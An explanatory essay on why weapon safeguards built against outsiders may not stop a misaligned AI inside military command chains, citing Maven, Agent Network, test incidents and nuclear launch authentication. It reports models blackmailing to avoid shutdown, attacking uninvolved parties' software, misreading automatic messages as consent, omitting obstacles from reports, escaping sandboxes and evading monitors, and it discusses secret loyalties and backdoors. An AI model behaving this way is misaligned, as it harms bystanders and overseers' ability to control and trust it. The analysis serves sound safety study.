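# Why safeguards against foreign capture may fail against an AI inside the command chain

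## Where AI sits in the command chain, and what anti-hijack safeguards check

Anti-hijack safeguards stop an outsider from seizing a weapon or sending it commands. Modern weapons receive commands over radio links and computer networks, which an enemy can reach without coming near the weapon. Militaries therefore encrypt the links, guard the keys, harden the hardware and require extra steps before a weapon can fire. Most of these measures check whether a command comes from someone authorized to send it.

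Over the past decade the United States and other countries have put artificial intelligence (AI) into the command chain, meaning the people and systems that prepare, approve, send and carry out a decision to use force. The software sorts intelligence, drafts plans and proposes targets, and it works inside the networks that the safeguards protect. A misaligned AI is one whose behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended. In the command chain, such a system could send a harmful command, or shape one that a human then sends, and the command would pass the safeguards' test. In 2026, AI agents that had not been instructed to attack anything broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into Australian government computers, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). A missile launch would be harder for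 an AI to cause than these break-ins, and how much harder depends on the AI's place in the command chain and which systems it can access.

### One strike order, step by step

A hypothetical squadron that flies armed drones has an AI planning tool, an AI targeting tool, a key server, two human approvers and a ground crew.

Satellite images and intercepted radio calls suggest that a truck-mounted rocket launcher has moved into a valley. The planning tool uses these reports to draft a mission for the next morning, with a choice of drones, a route, a fuel load and a time window. The targeting tool then searches surveillance video of the valley, marks one vehicle as the launcher, attaches a confidence score and proposes a drone and a missile to hit it.

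The proposal goes to the two approvers. The first, an intelligence officer, checks the identification of the vehicle. The second, the squadron commander, decides whether to strike. Each logs in with a smart card and a PIN. Once both have approved, the key server releases the secret key for that mission. The control station seals the order with the key and transmits it to the drone, which is still on the runway. The ground crew receives a matching task sheet, pulls the safety pin from the missile and clears the drone for take-off. The missile's fuze stays safe until its sensors register launch acceleration and a set distance of flight. A real strike involves more people, including lawyers and pilots, and the order of steps varies.

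Each safeguard along this route does a different job. An encrypted link scrambles the traffic between control station and drone and adds a check value to each message, to stop outsiders from reading or altering it. Key management, which covers making, distributing, replacing and cancelling secret keys, determines who can produce a valid message. Tamper-resistant hardware erases its secrets or stops working when someone opens it, to keep captors from extracting a drone's keys. An arming device keeps the weapon unable to fire until certain physical conditions are met.

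The check value is a short tag, *t* = MAC(*K*, *n*, *m*), which the control station computes from the message *m*, a running counter *n* and the secret key *K* using a function called a message authentication code. The station sends the message, the counter and the tag to the drone, which holds the same key, computes the tag again and compares the two. If an enemy has changed one digit of the coordinates, the tags differ and the drone discards the order. If an enemy records an order and plays it back the next day, the drone detects the replay from the old counter. A match shows that something holding *K* produced the message and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show whether the coordinates are those of a rocket launcher or a school.

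Authentication is checking who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, as the drone does with the tag. Authorisation is checking that the sender is permitted to give this order or take this action. For example, the intelligence officer's card is genuine, but the key server will not accept it in place of the commander's. A credential is a key, code, token or account that lets its holder prove an identity to a system; the smart cards, the PINs and the mission key are all credentials. An order is sound if it rests on true information and serves what the responsible commander intends, so an order can be authentic and authorised but still unsound.

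American policy on autonomous weapons has long treated security as protection against outsiders. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023, calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Older department wording referred instead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The directive goes beyond outside threats in one respect, by also asking for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, which made it due by early September. It argues that the software which fuses sensor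 feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

### Three attackers

Outsiders without credentials have to attack the equipment. They can jam the radio link, transmit forged orders, or bring down a drone and take it apart. Jamming may disrupt the mission, but it does not give them control of the weapon. The drone rejects forged orders when it checks their authentication tags, and tamper resistance is meant to make a captured drone useless to them.

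Stolen credentials help an attacker a good deal. If he has the commander's smart card and PIN, he can log in, because the system checks the card and the number but cannot identify the person using them. The defenders can still detect the theft if, for example, they notice a login from a strange location or the commander cannot find his card. They can then cancel the card and issue new keys.

An insider is a person or system whose legitimate access can do harm, on purpose or not. Both the intelligence officer and the targeting tool are insiders. If the officer knowingly approves a false identification, or the tool labels a bus as the launcher and both approvers accept the label, nobody has stolen a credential, and the approvals come from the right accounts, desks and shift. The drone receives the same valid tag whether the cause is treason or a software fault. Cancelling a credential would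 still stop further harm, but someone would first have to recognise the harm by other means. A foreign service can also work through an insider, for instance by feeding doctored imagery to the targeting tool, and the drone then receives a genuine order to carry out the attack.

### Maven and Agent Network

The squadron's two AI tools have a real counterpart in the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the American company Palantir supplies to the US Department of Defense (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it in detail, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The platform grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible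 targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. When a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks weapons that could strike it, with figures for time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks a weapon, orders the strike in the same interface and watches the result through the surveillance feeds.

Language models add a second layer. A former technology chief for the programme said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude filled this role at first. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the model's use, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and DefenseScoop reported that officials were poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October 2026. CSIS found it unclear whose models would take over in Maven. So a tool can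 keep its place in the command chain while the model inside it changes, and a judgement about the old model's reliability does not apply to the new one.

Maven has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A senior Pentagon official put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every combatant command uses it. The department's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). In March the deputy secretary ordered in a letter that Maven become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding (Reuters, carried by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*,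 2026).

The air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest public test. According to senior officials cited in Klare's (2026) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* cites an official's estimate that the platform can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. These numbers all measure speed. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence is a comparison of staffing. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion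 of Iraq. The recommendations' error rate is not public, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven performed in the war.

One strike in that campaign shows why error rates matter. On the first day, bombs hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that a continuing investigation had found the United States responsible, and Al-Monitor describes the building as a former military complex. If the planners were using outdated information about the site, every credential in the chain may have been valid even though the strike order was unsound, whether or not AI had any part in choosing the target.

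Agent Network is newer. MeriTalk, a trade news site, dates its unveiling to 25 June 2026. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. According to the Department of War's launch press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project supplies agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Three regional commands are partners, and the work builds on software from Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. MeriTalk reports that the project will start with decision-making and predictive targeting.

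According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. Palantir likewise maintains that people select and approve the targets in Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens its study of military decision software with that remark. These assurances come from the system's owner, its maker and its most prominent user. They address who decides, but not the software's permissions, such as whether an agent that scans an operational system can also write to it.

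### Advice and execution

An AI advises when a person has to act on its output before anything happens, and it executes when its output changes something directly, such as a network setting or the state of a weapon. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, makes nearly the same distinction in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, between AI that supports the kill chain (the process of finding and striking targets) and AI that controls it. A single tool can do both. The squadron's planning tool advises when it drafts a route for the commander to read, and it executes if the squadron lets it load the route into the drone.

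According to official accounts, Maven and Agent Network only advise on targeting. Vision of Humanity reports that a human officer reviews Maven's recommendations and either authorises the strike or sends the package up for further approval. But the recommendation and the strike order share one interface, so moving a step from advice to execution might take little more than a change of settings. The department's January strategy also gave Agent Network a wider remit than the June release did. Help Net Security summarises that remit as running from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain.

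AI that carries out tasks itself is common in office work and is arriving in cyber operations. CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), a report from a Defense Department information centre, defines agentic systems as able to make decisions and act with minimal human intervention. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026) that by mid-April 2026 staff had built over 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the department's in-house AI platform. Such agents can answer emails, update software and compile source material. An intelligence security official told Defense One, in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

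Army Cyber Command is going further by building a workforce of agents to run, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described in October 2026 how his staff decide, task by task, what an agent may do alone. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that a human in the loop safeguards all of the work for now. The command also wants an offensive tool codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. According to the project page, the agent must work "with minimal human oversight". Once operators had set the triggers for what and where to attack, it would enter an enemy network, copy itself to other devices, disable its target and erase itself. Help Net Security, drawing on documents that The Intercept obtained, found no sign of whether a working version exists. If one enters service, an AI will be carrying out attacks,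 though with code and on computers.

Other militaries have put AI in similar places. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that Israel has used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to pick targets from satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage, and that Ukraine used Palantir's MetaConstellation to merge commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson. In its Chinese example, which is further from the battlefield, a university team used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. A retired American general told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace human decision-makers outright, but his example was a hypothetical sensor-triggered gun, and he named no system. These accounts are mostly about intelligence and target selection,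 and they don't cover how orders travel to the weapon or who can release it.

### Release credentials and keys

The same gap exists for the United States. Public descriptions of Maven and Agent Network neither report nor rule out that an AI holds a credential that can release a weapon. A military would have good reason to keep such an arrangement secret, so the lack of reporting is weak evidence either way.

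AI's role in key management is just as unclear. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports, citing Politico, that US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) have set up a joint task force to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on their most highly classified networks. The NSA also produces cryptographic keys for the American military, so AI on its networks could in principle come close to the keys. In the report, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command names detecting threats, ranking vulnerabilities and speeding up decisions in cyber operations as uses for AI, but does not mention managing keys. The invented squadron's planning and targeting tools therefore resemble software already in service, while an AI that runs its key server remains an assumption.

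## The argument that valid access defeats safeguards built for outsiders

Insiders don't need to break a safeguard that is built to let them through. Security officers have long known this about people. The argument that it also holds for an AI in the command chain rests on four premises:

1. Anti-hijack safeguards check a command's origin and integrity, not its purpose.
2. An AI in planning, targeting or key management holds credentials, or shapes what credential holders approve.
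3. Such an AI may act against the intent of its principals, the people on whose behalf it works.
4. Nothing else between the AI and the weapon would stop the resulting order.

If all four premises are true, a military could keep every link encrypted and every key secret and still have its own software turn a weapon to a use nobody wanted. The first three premises show only that an unsound order could reach the weapon with a valid tag. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the fourth, so people can accept the first three and still disagree completely about the danger. The fourth is also the hardest to defend, because it is worded with "nothing" and one check that works would refute it, while the third is worded with "may" and a few good examples support it.

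### Origin and purpose

The drone in the hypothetical squadron illustrates the first premise, because its authentication tag does not depend on the commander's reasons. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, finds a similar gap in how institutions assess AI. Cybersecurity covers whether an outsider has breached the system, and test and evaluation covers whether it performs as specified. Neither fully covers whether a trusted component still deserves its access. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, is writing about intelligence agencies, but the drone's safeguards are divided in the same way.

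The best objection to the premise is that some safeguards check the content of an order and can reject it even if it is authentic and authorised. A drone can carry a map of areas it must not enter. A key server can issue a key that works only for one aircraft on one morning. Planning software can compare an order's coordinates with a list of schools and hospitals.

The premise holds in a weaker form. These measures compare an order with a stored rule or record. The map can keep the drone out of a neighbouring country, but it doesn't show whether a target inside the permitted valley is a rocket launcher or a bus. The list of schools protects a school only if somebody has entered that school, and if an AI maintains the list, the check depends on the component it is supposed to restrain. Stored limits are still worth having because they cap the harm that any insider, human or software, can do,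 but they don't establish whether an order within those limits is sound.

### Three routes through the squadron

Suppose the planning tool presents the squadron commander with three plans. According to the tool's figures, the first leaves too little fuel and the second arrives after the launcher will have moved. The third arrives on time, when the road beside the launcher is full of people. The commander picks the third and approves it with his own card. If the fuel and timing figures were wrong, he chose freely, but only after the tool had narrowed his options to one. An outsider would have to break into the network to change those figures, but the planning tool produces them as part of its normal function.

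If the squadron also lets the tool load the route into the drone, the commander could approve one route while the drone receives another. The commander's card can guard against this by cryptographically signing the mission file itself, so that any later change invalidates the signature and the drone rejects the file. But signing doesn't help if the order was already wrong when the commander read it, and most of the planning tool's influence comes before that point.

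The targeting tool's influence comes earlier still. It can put the wrong label on a vehicle or fail to mark the real launcher. The omission is harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen to question. The intelligence officer may be checking the identification against a clip that the tool selected. Graves describes the same problem in written intelligence, where an AI agent chooses which reports to include and how to rank them before the analyst begins reasoning. Her closest human comparison is Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union and rose to head his service's anti-Soviet counterintelligence section. Besides stealing secrets, he held a post in the system Britain and the United States used to understand their Soviet opponent.

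Key management is different because the AI would not have to mislead anyone. If an AI ran the key server and could use the mission key freely, it could produce a valid tag for an order that no human had seen, and the drone could not distinguish that order from an approved one. The AI would still need a way to transmit the order, and the missile would be harmless unless the ground crew had already pulled the pin for another mission. Even an AI that only managed accounts could change who counts as an approver, and one that could cancel keys could ground the squadron's drones by mistake.

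Engineers can close much of this route by keeping the key inside sealed hardware that computes a tag only after it has received both approvers' signatures. The server's software, AI or not, then never holds the key. This route would give an AI more direct power than the others, but it has the least evidence behind it because no public account describes an AI doing this job.

A sceptic can object that "shapes" in the second premise covers too much. Maps, weather forecasts and staff officers all shape what a commander approves, but nobody says that they hold his credentials, and he can always refuse. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but an AI differs from these in the volume and speed of its work. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a commentary by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicts that people will hand over so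 many tasks, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, that they cannot effectively supervise all of them and will have to trust the system.

Scharre's historical example is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Humans were in the loop both times, but they did not understand what the system was doing, partly because of the automation. After the second incident, the American military in effect took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. The case supports the second premise well, since people with full authority over a weapon acted on false information from a machine. It does not support the third, because Patriot was ordinary automation with no tendency to pursue anything.

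### Test evidence of misaligned behaviour

In June 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude model control of an invented company's email account. As Graves recounts, Claude read in the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most showed some tendency to blackmail, and in other scenarios models leaked confidential information. Anthropic called the behaviour "agentic misalignment".

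Critics can say that the researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious next step. Anthropic later offered a similar explanation, that the model had absorbed decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off and the scenario resembled that fiction. In May 2026 the company reported a near-zero blackmail rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Graves considers this improvement the wrong lesson to draw, because an agency still has to establish whether a trusted model is doing the job it is believed to be doing. The improvement does show that a developer can train away a failure it has found, but it is little evidence about failures for which nobody has yet written a test.

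The evidence from 2026 is closer to ordinary work, because the models had a legitimate task and nobody was threatening them. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. The models had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a stated target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The team generated 100 such scenarios and ran each five times. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk.

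In 29% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra tried to plant harmful code in the software of people uninvolved in the exercise. The figure was 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, although the team tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets it had already classed as out of bounds in its reasoning. It justified these attacks partly on the grounds that nobody had expressly forbidden them and that no other route was left.

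The researchers clarified the instructions in the ten scenarios that had provoked the most trouble by adding one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The drop is somewhat reassuring for a military, whose orders usually specify limits in more detail than a software exercise does. But attacks still occurred in about 8% of runs, despite an explicit rule against them.

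In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply it received was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after remarking that the message was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. In the squadron, a credential check would help against this failure. Even if a planning tool misread a routine message as the commander's consent, the key server would still require his card and PIN.

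Two features of the test limit what it can show about deployed systems. First, AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block such activity. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the aim was to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. Second, a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently from one that believes the consequences are real. Souly and colleagues call this simulation awareness and treat it as their main caveat. They think it may have driven some of the behaviour, though they still find the behaviour concerning.

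An incident outside the simulator bears on that caveat. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises the two investigations that followed. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI found that the model carried on even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unrelated to the exercise. Its reasoning often still treated them as simulated.

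The objection that "the model thought it was only a test" is therefore much less reassuring, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. A model could easily make this mistake in the armed forces, which train with the same software they use in combat. The US Army, for example, tried Maven in exercises before American forces used it against Iran. Still, Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models, and the spread between 83% and zero shows how much depends on which model is installed.

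OpenAI met a related problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026, before a planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become better at persisting until a task was complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. A planning cell would also want that persistence, since a tool that stops at every obstacle is of little use to it.

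OpenAI found in its own alignment tests that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's test. Both results can be correct, because AISI built its scenarios around one type of past incident while OpenAI's comparison covers many restrictions. A model's misbehaviour rate therefore means little unless readers know what the test covered.

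Results for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were mixed. OpenAI released it in November with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, interprets similar scores as a decline because he expects tests to mislead more as models improve. A commander would have particular reason to worry about the omitted obstacles, since a plan that leaves out a known problem is likely to look better than it is.

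None of these cases involved a weapon. The closest example in the public debate is a King's College London study in which language models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). That figure reflects the models' judgement in invented crises and doesn't show that they disobeyed anyone.

The test evidence also applies to only some of the software in the command chain. The models described here are all language models that plan, write and use tools. The part of Maven that draws boxes around vehicles is computer vision, which can make serious errors but has no plan to conceal. This evidence makes the third premise reasonable for a planning agent built on a language model but gives it little support for a simple image classifier. Nobody has published a rate for either kind of system in military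 service.

### Error, hidden aims and secret loyalty

Many specialists worry more about AI giving bad advice than about AI disobeying. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) names three difficulties with the AI in current weapon systems: people can't easily interpret its decisions, its behaviour shifts with new inputs, and its performance degrades after deployment. These problems can arise even if the software has no goals of its own. A commentary published by AI Frontiers argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons draws attention away from more realistic threats.

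Scharre of CNAS warns that language models invent facts, flatter their users and might give analysts information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy. He also describes AI "scheming", in which a system secretly works against its user or developer, as a new kind of insider threat for militaries. He says it requires new methods of evaluation and monitoring. His evidence for scheming comes from tests in which models have lied, manipulated files and deliberately underperformed.

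The record so far supports those who worry about bad advice, since the Patriot shootings killed people and no known case of scheming has. Leaders can also be misled without anyone betraying them. Graves recalls that Israel had many signs of the coming Egyptian and Syrian attack in October 1973, but its intelligence service discounted them because it was sure that Egypt would not strike before gaining air superiority. A model that ranks reports according to a mistaken assumption could repeat that failure even if it had no aims of its own.

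Inspecting software for random errors is very different from inspecting it for scheming. Suppose the targeting tool mislabels one vehicle in 100 at random. An auditor who checks 300 labels has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. But if a planning agent can recognise an audit and behaves well during it, 300 checks may find nothing, and the clean result would be misleading. Evaluation awareness therefore matters even to people who think scheming is rare.

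An AI may also appear to work for its institution while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought called this a secret loyalty in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Whoever designs a secret loyalty wants it to stay hidden, whereas developers would want to correct an AI that had acquired its own aims by accident in training.

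Suppose an official has arranged for the squadron's planning tool to favour him. The tool plans every ordinary mission honestly for two years, but during a political crisis it begins to prepare strikes that suit the official and to describe them as routine. Tests that look for blackmail or for attacks on outside software would not have found the fault, because the tool behaves badly only when the official's interests are at stake. An AI acting alone also can't pull a safety pin, but the official can have a friendly officer put on the roster for the morning of a strike.

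People who corrupt an AI model leave evidence that investigators can find, including messages, payments and changes to the training process. These people act for money or ideology, but Graves notes that AI models don't betray their users for either reason. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his means, and financial investigation helped to catch him. If an AI's aims arose by accident, investigators would have no payments to trace.

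The person behind a secret loyalty could also be working for another state. CNAS warns that enemies could poison a model's training data or plant a hidden backdoor in the model. A foreign service that succeeded would have its own insider in the command chain. Neither Anthropic's scenarios nor AISI's tested for secret loyalties, so we can't infer from the 2025 and 2026 results how common or feasible such loyalties are.

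### What else stands in the path

Taken literally, the fourth premise is false for the squadron, where two approvers, a ground crew and a fuze still stand between the AI tools and an explosion. If an AI took over the key server and sent an order by itself, the drone would still be on the runway with a missile that can't explode. Physical steps and the people who perform them are a real obstacle to that route.

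These safeguards obstruct the planning and targeting routes much less. Once both approvers have accepted a false label, the ground crew receives a task sheet for what looks like an ordinary mission and has no reason to refuse. The fuze also works normally, because it measures acceleration and distance whatever the target.

So the outcome depends heavily on the approvers. Suppose a targeting cell has to judge 1,000 recommendations an hour, which is one official's estimate of Maven's output, and one in 1,000 is unsound. If the approvers catch 99% of the unsound ones, one gets through about every 100 hours. If they catch half, one gets through every two hours, even though the software is equally reliable. All of these numbers except the official's estimate are invented. People who disagree about whether the danger is remote or urgent may be imagining different approvers.

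Defenders of current practice can point out that command chains have always contained people who might lie, err or defect. Armies had others check officers' work and never required every officer to be trustworthy. The AI cases offer some support for this argument. Souly and colleagues say that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of what they saw. Anthropic says the Mythos 5 attack did not succeed. OpenAI's own tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before public release.

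Other cases show outer defences failing. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports AISI's warning that sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, largely in tests where researchers had told them to try. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quotes it, that model is even better at this in some tests.

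Human insiders have beaten monitoring too. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in counterintelligence at the FBI. Routine monitoring never caught him, and the bureau identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Graves concludes from the Hanssen and Aldrich Ames cases that a trusted subject who understands the assurance system can influence what information reaches it.

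She also points out that investigators can pause a model, copy it and examine its internal activity, an advantage no spy-catcher had over Hanssen. Anthropic has built a tool that translates this activity into ordinary language, though only partly. When a model called Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. A review of its visible answers alone might have missed that. An agency would still have to choose to use such a tool.

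Neither side can settle the fourth premise in general. Proponents would have to show that every remaining check fails, in procedures that militaries mostly keep secret, while defenders often cite a check without saying what information the person performing it sees. To stop an unsound order, that person needs information that the AI has not supplied or filtered, enough time to use it, and the authority to halt the strike. An intelligence officer who studies the targeting tool's own clip for ten seconds has the authority but lacks independent information and has little time. With the same credentials, he could telephone an observer near the target, learn that the vehicle is a bus, and stop the strike.

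## How nuclear launch orders are authenticated, and what that proves

Militaries probably check nuclear launch orders more carefully than any others. American crews compare secret codes before they act, and mathematicians have calculated how small a forger's chances are. If a valid code still leaves some question about an order unanswered, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason.

Like the squadron's strike order, a launch order can be authentic and authorised without being sound. If a president orders retaliation for an attack that never took place, the order really comes from him and he has the right to give it, but it rests on false information.

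In the United States only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, but this was not always so. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that in 1959 Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions letting certain commanders authorise a nuclear response to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Later administrations withdrew these powers, the last of them apparently in 1992. Authorisation therefore depends on whom the rules name, and a government can change those rules without changing the codes.

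*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a related rule for the warheads themselves, called "authorization, environment, intent". A warhead should detonate only if the president or a lawful successor has authorised its use, its sensors have detected the right surroundings (weightlessness, for a missile warhead), and the officer commanding the unit has unambiguously ordered it. "Intent" here means that the officer meant to fire, and none of the three conditions requires the reason for firing to be true.

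### From the president to the crew

A military aide stays near the president at all times with a briefcase known as the football, which holds a list of strike plans and secure communications equipment. To order a strike, the president contacts a command centre, most likely the one in the Pentagon, and identifies himself with a code from a plastic card called the biscuit. The card does not carry the launch codes, although many people believe it does. Knight-Boyle explains that it only confirms the caller's identity, and even that depends on the card staying with its owner. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin.

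The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted emergency action message and broadcasts it to the launch crews. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. The centre could send it within a minute of hearing the president's decision.

Each crew has a sealed authenticator, a card with a secret code, in a safe under two-person control, so neither officer can use it alone. The crew opens the safe and compares the code on the card with the code in the message. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, the retired Navy captain Mel Lyman writes that on a submarine the two codes must match bit for bit.

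The president uses his card to identify himself to the command centre, and the crew uses the sealed authenticator to check that the order came from the centre. Because the crew never hears from the president directly, it has to trust the centre to have checked his identity and encoded the plan he chose.

Lyman also lists a check that doesn't involve codes. Before the captain acted, the message had to make sense in the context in which it arrived. This is the only step in his account that comes close to testing whether the order is sound, and a crew that received a launch order in a quiet week might well hesitate. But a submerged crew learns about the world largely through messages from the same military.

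### What changed for submarines in October 1997

For decades American missile submarines had no permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code supplied from outside. Most other American nuclear weapons had one. The Navy argued that a submarine launch needed so many people that a lock would add nothing.

In 1992 a commission led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons. It recommended locking one critical component of a submarine's launch system in a safe that the crew could not open on its own. The Navy chose to lock up the captain's key. Since 1 October 1997, crews have had to derive the safe's combination from a value in the emergency action message. The older check against the sealed authenticator is still required.

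A crew now has two independent signs that an order is real. According to the Naval Submarine League article, separate organisations create, distribute and install the two values along independent paths, and the values come together only at the top of the command. A spy who copied one would still lack the other.

Published accounts emphasise different purposes for the lock. Lyman says the commission examined the danger of a rogue crew and rejected it as a fallacy, and that the change was meant to give captains more confidence in a launch order. Knight-Boyle describes the change as ending the crews' technical ability to launch after losing contact with national leaders. The lock serves both purposes, whichever mattered more to its designers.

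It does much less against an insider at the top, where both values are available. They travel in the same message, so anyone who can get the top command to send it, by legitimate persuasion or by deceit, doesn't need to steal either value.

### The odds against a forger

Nuclear command and control drove the development of one-time authentication codes. They produce a tag much as the squadron's message authentication code does, but the sender and receiver use each secret key only once. The squadron's code is secure only as long as an enemy lacks the computing power or the method to break it. A one-time code limits a forger's chance of success no matter how powerful his computers are.

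*Nuclear Command and Control* gives a toy example. A commander sends a three-digit number. An even number means "Attack Russia" and an odd one means "Attack China". A genuine number must also leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Both rules are secret. So 686 is a valid order to attack Russia, and 349 is a valid order to attack China. An enemy who knows the general scheme but not the key has only a 1 in 337 chance of guessing a number that the receiver will accept.

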